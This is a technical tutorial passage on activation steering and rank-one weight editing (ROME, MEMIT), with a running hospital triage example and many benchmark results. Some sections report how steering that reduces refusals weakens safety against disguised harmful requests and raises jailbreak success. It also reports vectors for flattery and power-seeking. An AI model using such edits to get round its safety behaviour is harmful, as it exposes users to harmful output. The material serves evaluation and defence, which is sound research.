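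The operator computes the vector beforehand, outside vLLM. A configuration file specifies the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector. Individual requests can override these settings, so the hospital could steer only the messages that its probe flags. The probe would have to run first, or on an earlier layer of the same run. The file works only for the model it was written for. Operators can write their own component for a rule that the plug-in doesn't provide, but each additional layer or complex calculation takes time and memory.

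An operator should repeat the tests after moving to the serving system. When Lu and colleagues switched some experiments from a standard research library to vLLM, benchmark scores were consistently 2–3% lower. A difference of that size could hide a small side effect of steering or look like one.

### Choosing layers for each input

Most operators choose the layers and strength once and use them for every request. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a single strength often works poorly across varied inputs. Nelwan and Wicaksono found a similar problem with fixed layers in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026). They tested two models with eight billion weights each on yes/no questions about six traits, such as a desire to create allies. They tried every combination of three layers on each question, and the best combination varied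 between questions. For one of the models, a standard method that used the same three layers for all questions made results worse on three of the six traits.

Steering at more layers doesn't solve this. The researchers had the models explain their answers and counted how often steering made the text much less natural. Of the 942 cases they found, 915 involved the same model and trait, with 30 at three layers, 261 at four and 624 at five. If each of five layers adds a vector of strength 2 and the changes carry forward, the total is 10. Capping avoids this accumulation because a layer adds nothing if the projection is already at the floor. That may be why Lu and colleagues could cap 16 layers without measurable harm.

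Nelwan and Wicaksono needed the right answer to find the best layers, but an operator won't have it when the model is in use, so they trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. A second classifier predicts which answer steering should favour. The software then steers one layer, checks the effect in a short run, and adds layers from the ranking until they stop helping. Steering three layers chosen from the predicted rankings achieved 93% of the best possible gain on Llama-3-8B and 65% on Aya-Expanse-8B. The Aya figure is less certain because some traits had only a handful of questions on which steering could still improve the answer.

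The hospital would have trouble using this system because it would need the network that ranks the layers, the second classifier and several short runs per message. In triage, the second classifier would also have to predict whether a message should be labelled urgent or routine, and if it could do that reliably, the hospital could use its prediction as the label.

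## Testing whether steering works and what else it changes

Suppose the hospital finds a steering vector that helps the model catch some emergencies it previously missed. That could happen for reasons that have little to do with emergencies, and the vector could also make the model worse at other things. The hospital has to test for both before it steers a live system.

### Controls for a test of steering

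Adding any large enough vector to the residual stream changes some of the model's answers. If most of the hospital's errors are emergencies labelled "routine", even a random vector will correct a few of them, because the only other label is "urgent". The hospital should therefore repeat the test with *random directions* and check that they correct fewer errors.

Researchers usually measure how close two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given direction. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.017, so a random direction contains almost nothing of the steering vector. If $k$ out of $B$ random directions do at least as well as the steering vector, the probability that a vector no better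 than random would rank at least this high is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. With 19 random directions, this probability can't fall below 5%, and reaching 1% takes at least 99.

The random directions should also have the same size as the steering vector, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead scale every vector until it has the same effect on unrelated prompts. They measure that effect as

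$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ gives the model's token probabilities for prompt $x$ without steering, and $p_{cv}$ gives them with vector $v$ at strength $c$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

As with prompts, the test messages must not include any used to build the vector or to choose the layer and strength. The strength must also stay fixed throughout the test, because the hospital will have to choose one setting before the messages arrive.

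### Gains that shrink when the prompt changes

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under this last restriction in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They applied four methods to six models with between 2 and 13 billion weights, and tried to change eight behaviours, including hallucination, flattery and refusal. All the tests were multiple choice, and the main score was the average probability the model gave to the desired answer. For each method, they chose one steering strength using separate data and kept it for everything else.

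A method then had to control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve accuracy on general benchmarks, and keep working when the prompt changed. The changes included giving the model a role, rewriting the template around the question, and encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The table shows hallucination results for the difference of means and for inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads.

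| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Role added | Template changed | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, difference of means | 59% | 78% | 67% | 72% | 49% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 59% | 83% | 68% | 68% | 48% |
| Gemma-7B, difference of means | 66% | 80% | 75% | 78% | 49% |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 66% | 75% | 71% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difference of means | 46% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 51% |
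| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 46% | 51% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Steering improved Llama's score by 19 or 24 points on ordinary prompts. If the unsteered score stays at 59% when the prompt contains a role, only 8 or 9 points of that gain remain. This is a risk for the hospital, since someone will probably edit its system prompt eventually. Qwen lost none of its gain, but that gain was small. Changing the prompt can also help, as on refusal, where adding a role raised the steered score of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 75% to 86%.

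The scores in the Base64 column are harder to interpret. They are close to random guessing between two options, and models this small may be unable to read Base64. In that case, the drop doesn't show a flaw in steering.

Ding and colleagues report results on every gate for refusal, using two methods, the difference of means and ITI, on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, which required a high enough score, a large enough improvement and stable results. The difference of means preserved general abilities in all four models, while ITI preserved them in none. Only the difference of means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

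Even Gemma's pass is less impressive than it seems. The gate divides a model's worst score on changed prompts by its score on ordinary ones. Gemma fell from 58% to 48%, a ratio of 0.83, while Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 77% to 51%, a ratio of 0.66. Gemma passed because its ordinary score was lower to begin with, and it still scored below Llama on the changed prompts. The hospital would learn more by comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts.

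### Vectors that only favour a label

A steering vector can correct every error in a test set without improving the model's judgement. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found an example in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When asked whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, the model always answered that it follows. It almost always correctly accepted that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob".

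Researchers computed a steering vector from a model's average activations on its right and wrong answers and added it at layer 13 of 16. Steering only the questions whose correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. The researchers then steered 500 questions where the correct answer was that the statement does follow. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called 298 of them contradictions.

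The arithmetic of the last layers explains this. Suppose that the layers after the steered one change little, and that $w_c$ and $w_e$ are the vectors that turn activations into scores for "contradiction" and "entailment". Steering changes the difference between the two scores to

$$(w_c - w_e)\cdot(h + \alpha \hat v) = (w_c - w_e)\cdot h + \alpha\,(w_c - w_e)\cdot \hat v$$

The last term doesn't depend on $h$, so it favours one label by the same amount whatever the question. Yuan and Vlachos got the same accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks by adding a constant to the label's score instead of steering the activations. Steering only the final label token produced the whole effect, while steering only the reasoning before it produced none.

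Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same size would not have exposed the problem, because the random vectors left the answers unchanged.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it subtracts the average activations of missed emergencies from those of emergencies the model caught, the vector will contain the difference between the labels, because every caught emergency is labeled "urgent" and every missed one "routine". One remedy Yuan and Vlachos suggest is to balance the labels. The hospital would compare right answers, half "urgent" and half "routine", with wrong answers in the same proportions, so that the label cancels out.

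To check the result, the hospital should steer the model on routine messages that it already labels correctly and count the new false alarms. The hospital should also try adding a constant to the score for "urgent" instead of steering. If that catches as many emergencies with the same number of false alarms, the hospital doesn't need a steering vector.

Steering only the messages that need it avoided the false alarms in the experiment, but the researchers used the correct answers to choose those messages. The paper is also inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength fixes the errors without damaging other answers, but a table shows 100% accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths from 0.25 to 1. It would be worth testing several strengths before giving up on a vector.

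### What the vector has changed

Even a vector that has a clearly larger effect than random directions may not have the effect it is named for. Luo and colleagues studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average. When the disturbance to unrelated prompts was held equal, 320 random directions shifted the preference by 1.12 on average, 26.5% as much, and none shifted it as much as the vector did.

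So the direction matters, but many other directions could also pass this control. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions shows that the vector is roughly in the right region of activation space, but doesn't show that it is the one direction for flattery.

They also tried a stricter comparison, rebuilding the vector from the same pairs of texts but swapping the two texts in randomly chosen pairs. Four of 320 such vectors did better than the original, so the original failed the test they had set in advance. But all four were close to the original, with cosines above 0.80. This happens when the differences between paired texts lie mostly along one line. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference, but the sum often still lies close to that line. The comparison therefore can't easily distinguish a meaningful vector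 from a meaningless one.

A more practical check is to test the opposite situation too. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons. Steering made the true answer more likely in all four when the user was wrong, but less likely in three of them when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models more inclined to disagree, which would have looked like success in a test with only mistaken users.

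The exception was Qwen under one of the two scoring methods. But when human raters read freely written answers, the pattern reversed. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right, while Qwen gained less than two points. So the hospital should have someone read the steered model's advice as well as count its labels.

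The effect also carried over poorly to a new collection of factual claims, on which the researchers built and tested vectors for these two models and Gemma-3-27B. None of the three models became reliably more accurate on 1,024 new test claims, and the vector moved Gemma's scores slightly in the wrong direction.

### Steering compared with prompting

A vector that passes these tests can still have side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine aspects of safety, including refusal, bias and hallucination, reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others. A fair evaluation compares these side effects with those of a prompt that achieves the same benefit.

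In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion weights. They used a set of 15 measures that they call SteerScope. The models had to express 500 different concepts in answers to ordinary requests. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. Other measures covered knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

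For every method with an adjustable strength, one study plotted the gain in expressing the concept against an average of 11 side effects. Some steering methods expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt that a language model had written for each one, but on both models they also caused more side effects whenever they did so. Earlier benchmarks used fewer measures, so they ranked these methods above prompting.

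The next table gives some results for the smaller model, relative to the same model without a patch. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
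| A-PSR (learned vectors at all layers, strength varies by token) | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a second network produces the vector) | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

A-PSR had 37% more effect than the prompt in English, but more than four times the loss of relevance. The difference of means, the easiest method for the hospital to use, had a third of the prompt's effect and more than twice its loss of relevance. Methods that learned their vectors by optimisation generally had better trade-offs than those that computed them directly from activations. One advantage of the difference of means was that it kept much of its effect when built from only a few examples.

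The difference of means worked as well on the concept in the other four languages as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. Testing only in English would not have revealed these larger losses.

The task probably favours prompts, however. The concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, and many have little to do with the request, so an answer that expresses one strongly may have to be less relevant. A capable model can also follow a simple instruction to mention a concept. The hospital would try steering only after a prompt had failed to correct the triage errors, and SteerScope doesn't measure how the methods compare on faults that a prompt can't fix. Yang and colleagues also used layer 20 for all methods that steer a single layer, and some of these might do better at a different layer.

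Very weak steering sometimes slightly improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed these improvements or turned them into losses, so they came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model.

### Forecasting side effects

Nobody can test everything a steering vector might change, so it would help to predict which behaviours to check. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of many behaviours affects the others. The researchers defined 67 behaviours, from explaining code to recognising harmful intent, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

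They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts and had another model rate every answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to measure how much the rating of one changed as they steered the other more strongly. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, which comes to roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, and a few exceeded one point. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007.

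A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering towards initiative, for example, changed Gemma-3-4B's answers in 36 other respects. If the hospital's vector makes the model write more, many of its other qualities may change too, and answer length is easy to check early.

A common but weak way to look for side effects is to check whether the steering vector has a high cosine with the directions for other behaviours. Ong and colleagues found that such similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in coupling, and that vectors with a low cosine to the refusal direction were no safer for refusal.

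One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two traits is steered, while the cosine between their vectors is the same in either order. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

Their own forecast avoids the problem by using a steering vector for the behaviour someone changes and a probe for the behaviour it might affect. It needs only answers from the unsteered model, about 1,300 to 2,000 of them. From these, they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations a few layers after the steered one, and a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

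$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

For example, suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged. Behaviour A has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, 0), and behaviour B has the steering vector (−1, 2) and the probe (1, 2). Steering A then raises B's score by 1, while steering B lowers A's score by 1.

Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking side effects by size. Predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, whereas two halves of the measured data correlated at 0.79 or higher. Some behaviours are easily disturbed by any vector, and a list of those behaviours identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did.

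The forecast could help the hospital decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. All the ratings also depend on a language model's judgement. A second model agreed closely with the first, but human raters who didn't know which answers were steered confirmed the ordering for only four of 15 important behaviours.

### Three kinds of specificity

How serious a side effect is depends partly on how closely it is related to the fault. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides *specificity*, which the hospital's test plan calls locality, into three kinds. *General specificity* means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means it keeps behaviours closely related to the one that steering changes. *Robust specificity* means it keeps those related behaviours even when the inputs differ from the ones used to build the vector.

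The hospital could test general specificity by having the model summarise letters. It could test control specificity by checking whether the model labels near misses correctly, and robust specificity by repeating that check on near misses from another clinic or in another language. The distinction is useful because most earlier papers on steering had measured only general specificity.

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models with up to eight billion weights. In one experiment, they tried to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Most methods worked, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The models also still refused openly harmful requests in most cases, so the steering vectors would have passed an ordinary safety test. But when the researchers disguised the harmful requests, steering made all four models easier to mislead,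 even though the examples used to build the vectors included harmful requests with refusals.

Their explanation is that disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised ones. The methods that reduced unnecessary refusals the most also tended to weaken safety the most.

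The same pattern appeared when steering was used on a problem unrelated to harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted the models' training. The models did so, and still answered correctly from memory when there was no document, but they also became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading text. A hospital that steers its model to follow retrieved guidelines could have this problem whenever the search returns the wrong page.

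Goyal and Daumé used only small models because they had limited computing power, and most of the other evidence on side effects also comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. It is hard to say how well these results carry over to larger models. Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's general ability, while Lu and colleagues found that capping did not. The hospital's model is small, so the evidence applies to it fairly directly.

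### Reducing the side effects

If the harmful part of a steering vector is separate from the useful part, an operator could remove it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, do this for vectors that weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. They look for a unit direction $r$ and subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$v^* = v - (r \cdot v)\,r$$

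For example, if $v = (3, 4)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, this leaves $(3, 0)$. Removing the known direction for refusal helped little, so Li and Kasneci learn $r$ by optimisation. They choose $r$ to make the steered model as likely as possible to refuse harmful requests, subject to two limits. On prompts about the intended behaviour, the model's answers must stay close to those it gave with the original vector, and it must not refuse more harmless requests than the unsteered model does. Whenever a result exceeds a limit, the procedure gives that limit more weight.

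Researchers tested steering vectors for three behaviours, such as seeking power, in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. On Qwen2.5-14B, jailbreaks succeeded 9.0% of the time without steering and 26.8% with it. Removing the refusal direction lowered the rate with steering to 18.8%, and removing the learned direction $r$ lowered it to 7.5%. The improvement also held for kinds of attack they had not used to find $r$.

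The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous were up to about four percentage points higher than with the original vectors. Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model refused harmless requests 13 points more often than the unsteered model when the limit on such refusals was dropped, and 50 points more often when both limits were dropped.

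This is good evidence that operators can avoid some of the damage, but only for side effects they already know about and have examples of. For instance, the hospital could adapt the method to protect correct "routine" labels. But if the vector does nothing except favour "urgent", removing the harmful part would leave nothing useful.

Other side effects are unknown in advance, and for these Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a more general approach. Their method, COAST, treats some changes to the activations as more costly than others. If $h$ is the original activation and $x$ the steered one, the estimated damage is

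$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\,(x - h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{ref}}\,h_{\text{ref}}^\top\big]$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ stands for activations recorded on ordinary text. A direction in which ordinary activations are large gets a high cost, on the assumption that the model uses it a lot. If $\Sigma$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving by 1 along the first coordinate costs 4, and moving by 1 along the second costs 1. COAST looks for the $x$ with the least damage that has the same length as $h$ and a chosen cosine with the steering direction.

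On four models with three to 14 billion weights, COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on general benchmarks than plain addition at the same level of steering success. Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the length of the activations fixed, because a simple rotation towards the steering direction, which also keeps the length fixed but uses no weighting, did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, COAST had a success rate of 54.8% on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.9% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 52.7% and 7.6% for rotation. The average accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.33 points on any of the four models.

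Nguyen and colleagues also report that estimated damage correlates strongly with lost accuracy, but they combined results from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would increase both. They measured success by how often the steered model complied with harmful requests, so their experiments show that a steered model can keep its knowledge and reasoning, but not whether it can stay safe.

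COAST slows the model by 1–4%, and the hospital could compute $\Sigma$ from its own unlabelled messages. Because the difference was so small, the hospital could reasonably try plain rotation first and use COAST only if rotation still damages other answers.

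## Making a rank-one edit to the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) replaces a single fact by changing the model's weights, whereas steering changes its activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their running example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

### A weight matrix as a memory

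Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector from the residual stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. In GPT-2 XL, the model Meng and colleagues mostly used, the first matrix expands the vector from 1,600 to 6,400 numbers, and $W$ reduces it back to 1,600.

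ROME treats $W$ as a memory. The long vector $k$ that goes into it is the *key*, and the output $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream, is the *value*. If the keys were perpendicular and had length 1, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

would store every pair exactly, because multiplying it by $k_j$ removes all the terms except $v_j$. Real keys overlap, so changing what the matrix returns for one of them also affects others.

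### Finding the layer

To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly. It gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. When they added random noise to the tokens that name the subject, that probability fell to about 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one vector to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

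This recovery came mostly from the feed-forward parts. Restoring their outputs over ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. The proposed explanation is that once the model has read the subject's full name, the middle layers look up the subject's properties, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer had almost no effect, so the model seems to assemble a fact over several layers, and the experiment doesn't show that one matrix contains it. Meng and colleagues suspect that any middle layer could hold the fact, and they edit layer 18. The last token of a name isn't always the important one, since the word that mattered for the location of Mitsubishi Electric was "Mitsubishi".

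An operator doesn't have to repeat this search. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, uses the default layer settings in EasyEdit, a software package for model editing.

### Computing the key and the value

The key should represent the subject in any context. Meng and colleagues put each of 20 short random openings in front of the subject's name, record the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token, and average the 20 vectors. Without the openings, their overall score for the edits fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

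The value has to make the model give the new answer, and no formula gives it directly. They replace the output of $W$ at the subject's last token with a vector $z$ and adjust $z$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(\text{new answer} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", $x_j$ is one of the $N$ random openings, and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ for a prompt $p'$ of the form "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. Gradient descent adjusts $z$ for at most 20 steps while the weights stay fixed. The final $z$ is the value $v$.

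### Deriving the update

The new matrix $W'$ must send $k$ to $v$ and should otherwise behave as before. Let $D = W' - W$ be the change, and let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ be ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues recorded 100,000 of these by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert D k_i \rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad (W + D)\,k = v$$

The sum equals $\mathrm{tr}(D C D^{\top})$, where $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$ is the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys. It records how large each number in a key usually is and which numbers tend to be large together. With a column $\mu$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

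$$D C = \mu k^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \mu\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

because $C$ is symmetric. Multiplying both sides by $k$ and using $Dk = v - Wk$ gives $\mu = (v - Wk)/(k^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, so

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

This edit is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The column is the difference between the value the operator wants and the one the matrix gives now. Using the average of the $k_i k_i^{\top}$ instead of their sum makes no difference, because the factor cancels.

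Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that $W$ is already the best possible fit to the facts it stores. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive it without that assumption, requiring only that outputs on ordinary keys stay the same, as above. They also note that $C$ is invertible only if the sample contains enough independent keys, at least 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. A sample of 100,000 should normally be plenty.

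For any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$D k' = g(k')\,(v - Wk), \qquad g(k') = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

So the edit always adds the same vector, and only the amount varies. Good generality requires $g$ to be close to 1 whenever someone mentions the subject in other words, and good locality requires it to be close to 0 for everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers, and

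$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $C^{-1}k = (4/3, -2/3)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 4/3$, so the row is $(1, -0.5)$. The column is $v - Wk = (-1, 1)$. Adding their product to $W$ gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

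| Key | $g$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.1), a rephrasing | 0.85 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.95) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The rephrasing gets 85% of the change, which may or may not be enough to alter the model's answer. The key (0.5, 1) keeps its output, but (0, 1) does not, even though it is perpendicular to the edited key. This happens because the two numbers in ordinary keys tend to be large together, as the 0.5 in $C$ shows, which makes keys like (0.5, 1) more typical than (0, 1). The formula preserves the output for the more typical key, even though doing so changes the output for the less typical one.

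Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would reverse this. The key (0, 1) would keep its output, and (0.5, 1) would give (0, 1.5). The average squared change over ordinary keys would be 2, compared with 1.5 for the correct formula.

Protection therefore depends on which texts the ordinary keys came from. Patients' messages, with their misspellings and drug names, don't look much like Wikipedia. If the hospital edited its model, it should probably add these messages to the sample, which it can do without labeling them.

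### Results on single facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they assembled for this purpose. They used false statements because a model may already give a true one a fairly high probability, which would make the edit look more effective than it is. The table shows results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit counted as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the old answer had to remain more probable than the new one.

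| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either also changed answers about similar subjects or failed on many rephrasings, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. The measure is lenient, however, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one and may not be the model's most probable answer. Results on the larger GPT-J were similar.

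Once $C$ is available, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a workstation GPU. But most of the evidence concerns very short answers. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work and covers only one-token answers, while the hospital's emergency number would usually be several tokens long.

### Editing many facts at once

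If the operator has several facts to change, the keys become the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values the columns of $V$. Gupta and colleagues extend ROME's exact constraint to this case in a method they call EMMET:

$$W' = W + (V - WK)\,(K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}$$

With one key, this is ROME's formula. With $m$ facts the change generally has rank $m$, so it's no longer a rank-one edit.

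Every exact constraint reduces the freedom to protect other keys. In the two-dimensional example, two edits with independent keys would determine all of $W'$, leaving no freedom to protect anything else. GPT-2 XL has room for far more edits, but similar keys cause problems well before that room runs out. If two keys are nearly the same and their values differ, the matrix can satisfy both constraints only if small changes in the key produce large changes in the output. Gupta and colleagues found that inverting $K^{\top}C^{-1}K$ was often numerically unstable. To prevent this, they add 0.1 to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it, so the constraints no longer hold exactly.

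MEMIT, the method that *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, gives up exactness from the start. It minimises the error on the new facts plus $\lambda$ times the change on ordinary keys:

$$W' = W + (V - WK)\,K^{\top}(\lambda C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

For one fact, this makes a fraction $a/(\lambda + a)$ of the change ROME would make, where $a = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$. In the worked example $a$ is 4/3, so the fraction is 93% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 57% for $\lambda = 1$.

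In practice the two constraints behave much alike. When Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to one layer of Llama-2-7B, the exact constraint succeeded on 96.7% of rephrasings and MEMIT's on 91.7%. MEMIT's did slightly better on similar subjects, at 82.8% against 80.8%. MEMIT normally divides the change among several layers. When limited to one layer, it could handle batches of up to 256 facts in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Editing more layers helped with larger batches, except in Llama-2. The original MEMIT paper reports that most of 10,000 facts edited into GPT-J at once could be recalled, with little effect on unrelated facts.

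The edited weights may not produce the values that the optimisation found, so Baghel and colleagues run the whole procedure again on the edited model. For batches of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the share of new answers that were the model's first choice rose from 79% after one round of MEMIT to almost 100% after four, while the share of similar subjects left unchanged fell from 75% to 69%. In Llama-2-7B, however, a second round reduced the success rate from 92% to 14%.

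Faults usually turn up one at a time, but editing a model repeatedly works much worse than making all the edits in one batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace this to the weights, which can grow steadily larger if each edit ignores the earlier ones. They fix this by keeping a running total of the matrices $kk^{\top}$ from all earlier edits and computing every key and value from the original model. For a single layer, this is mathematically equivalent to one batch edit. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the new answer was the model's first choice for 91% of edited prompts but only 49% of rephrasings. Accuracy on MMLU was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

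A simpler option for a hospital with a few dozen edits is to keep the original file and a list of the facts, and redo the whole batch from the original whenever the list changes. The hospital can then remove an edit by just deleting its fact from the list and running the batch again.

### Leaving ordinary keys completely alone

Liu and colleagues write the different methods as a single objective that weights the error for new facts by $\lambda_1$ and the change to ordinary keys by $\lambda_2$. The objective gives the exact constraint of ROME and EMMET as $\lambda_1$ goes to infinity, and *null-space editing*, which the 2024 method AlphaEdit uses, as $\lambda_2$ does.

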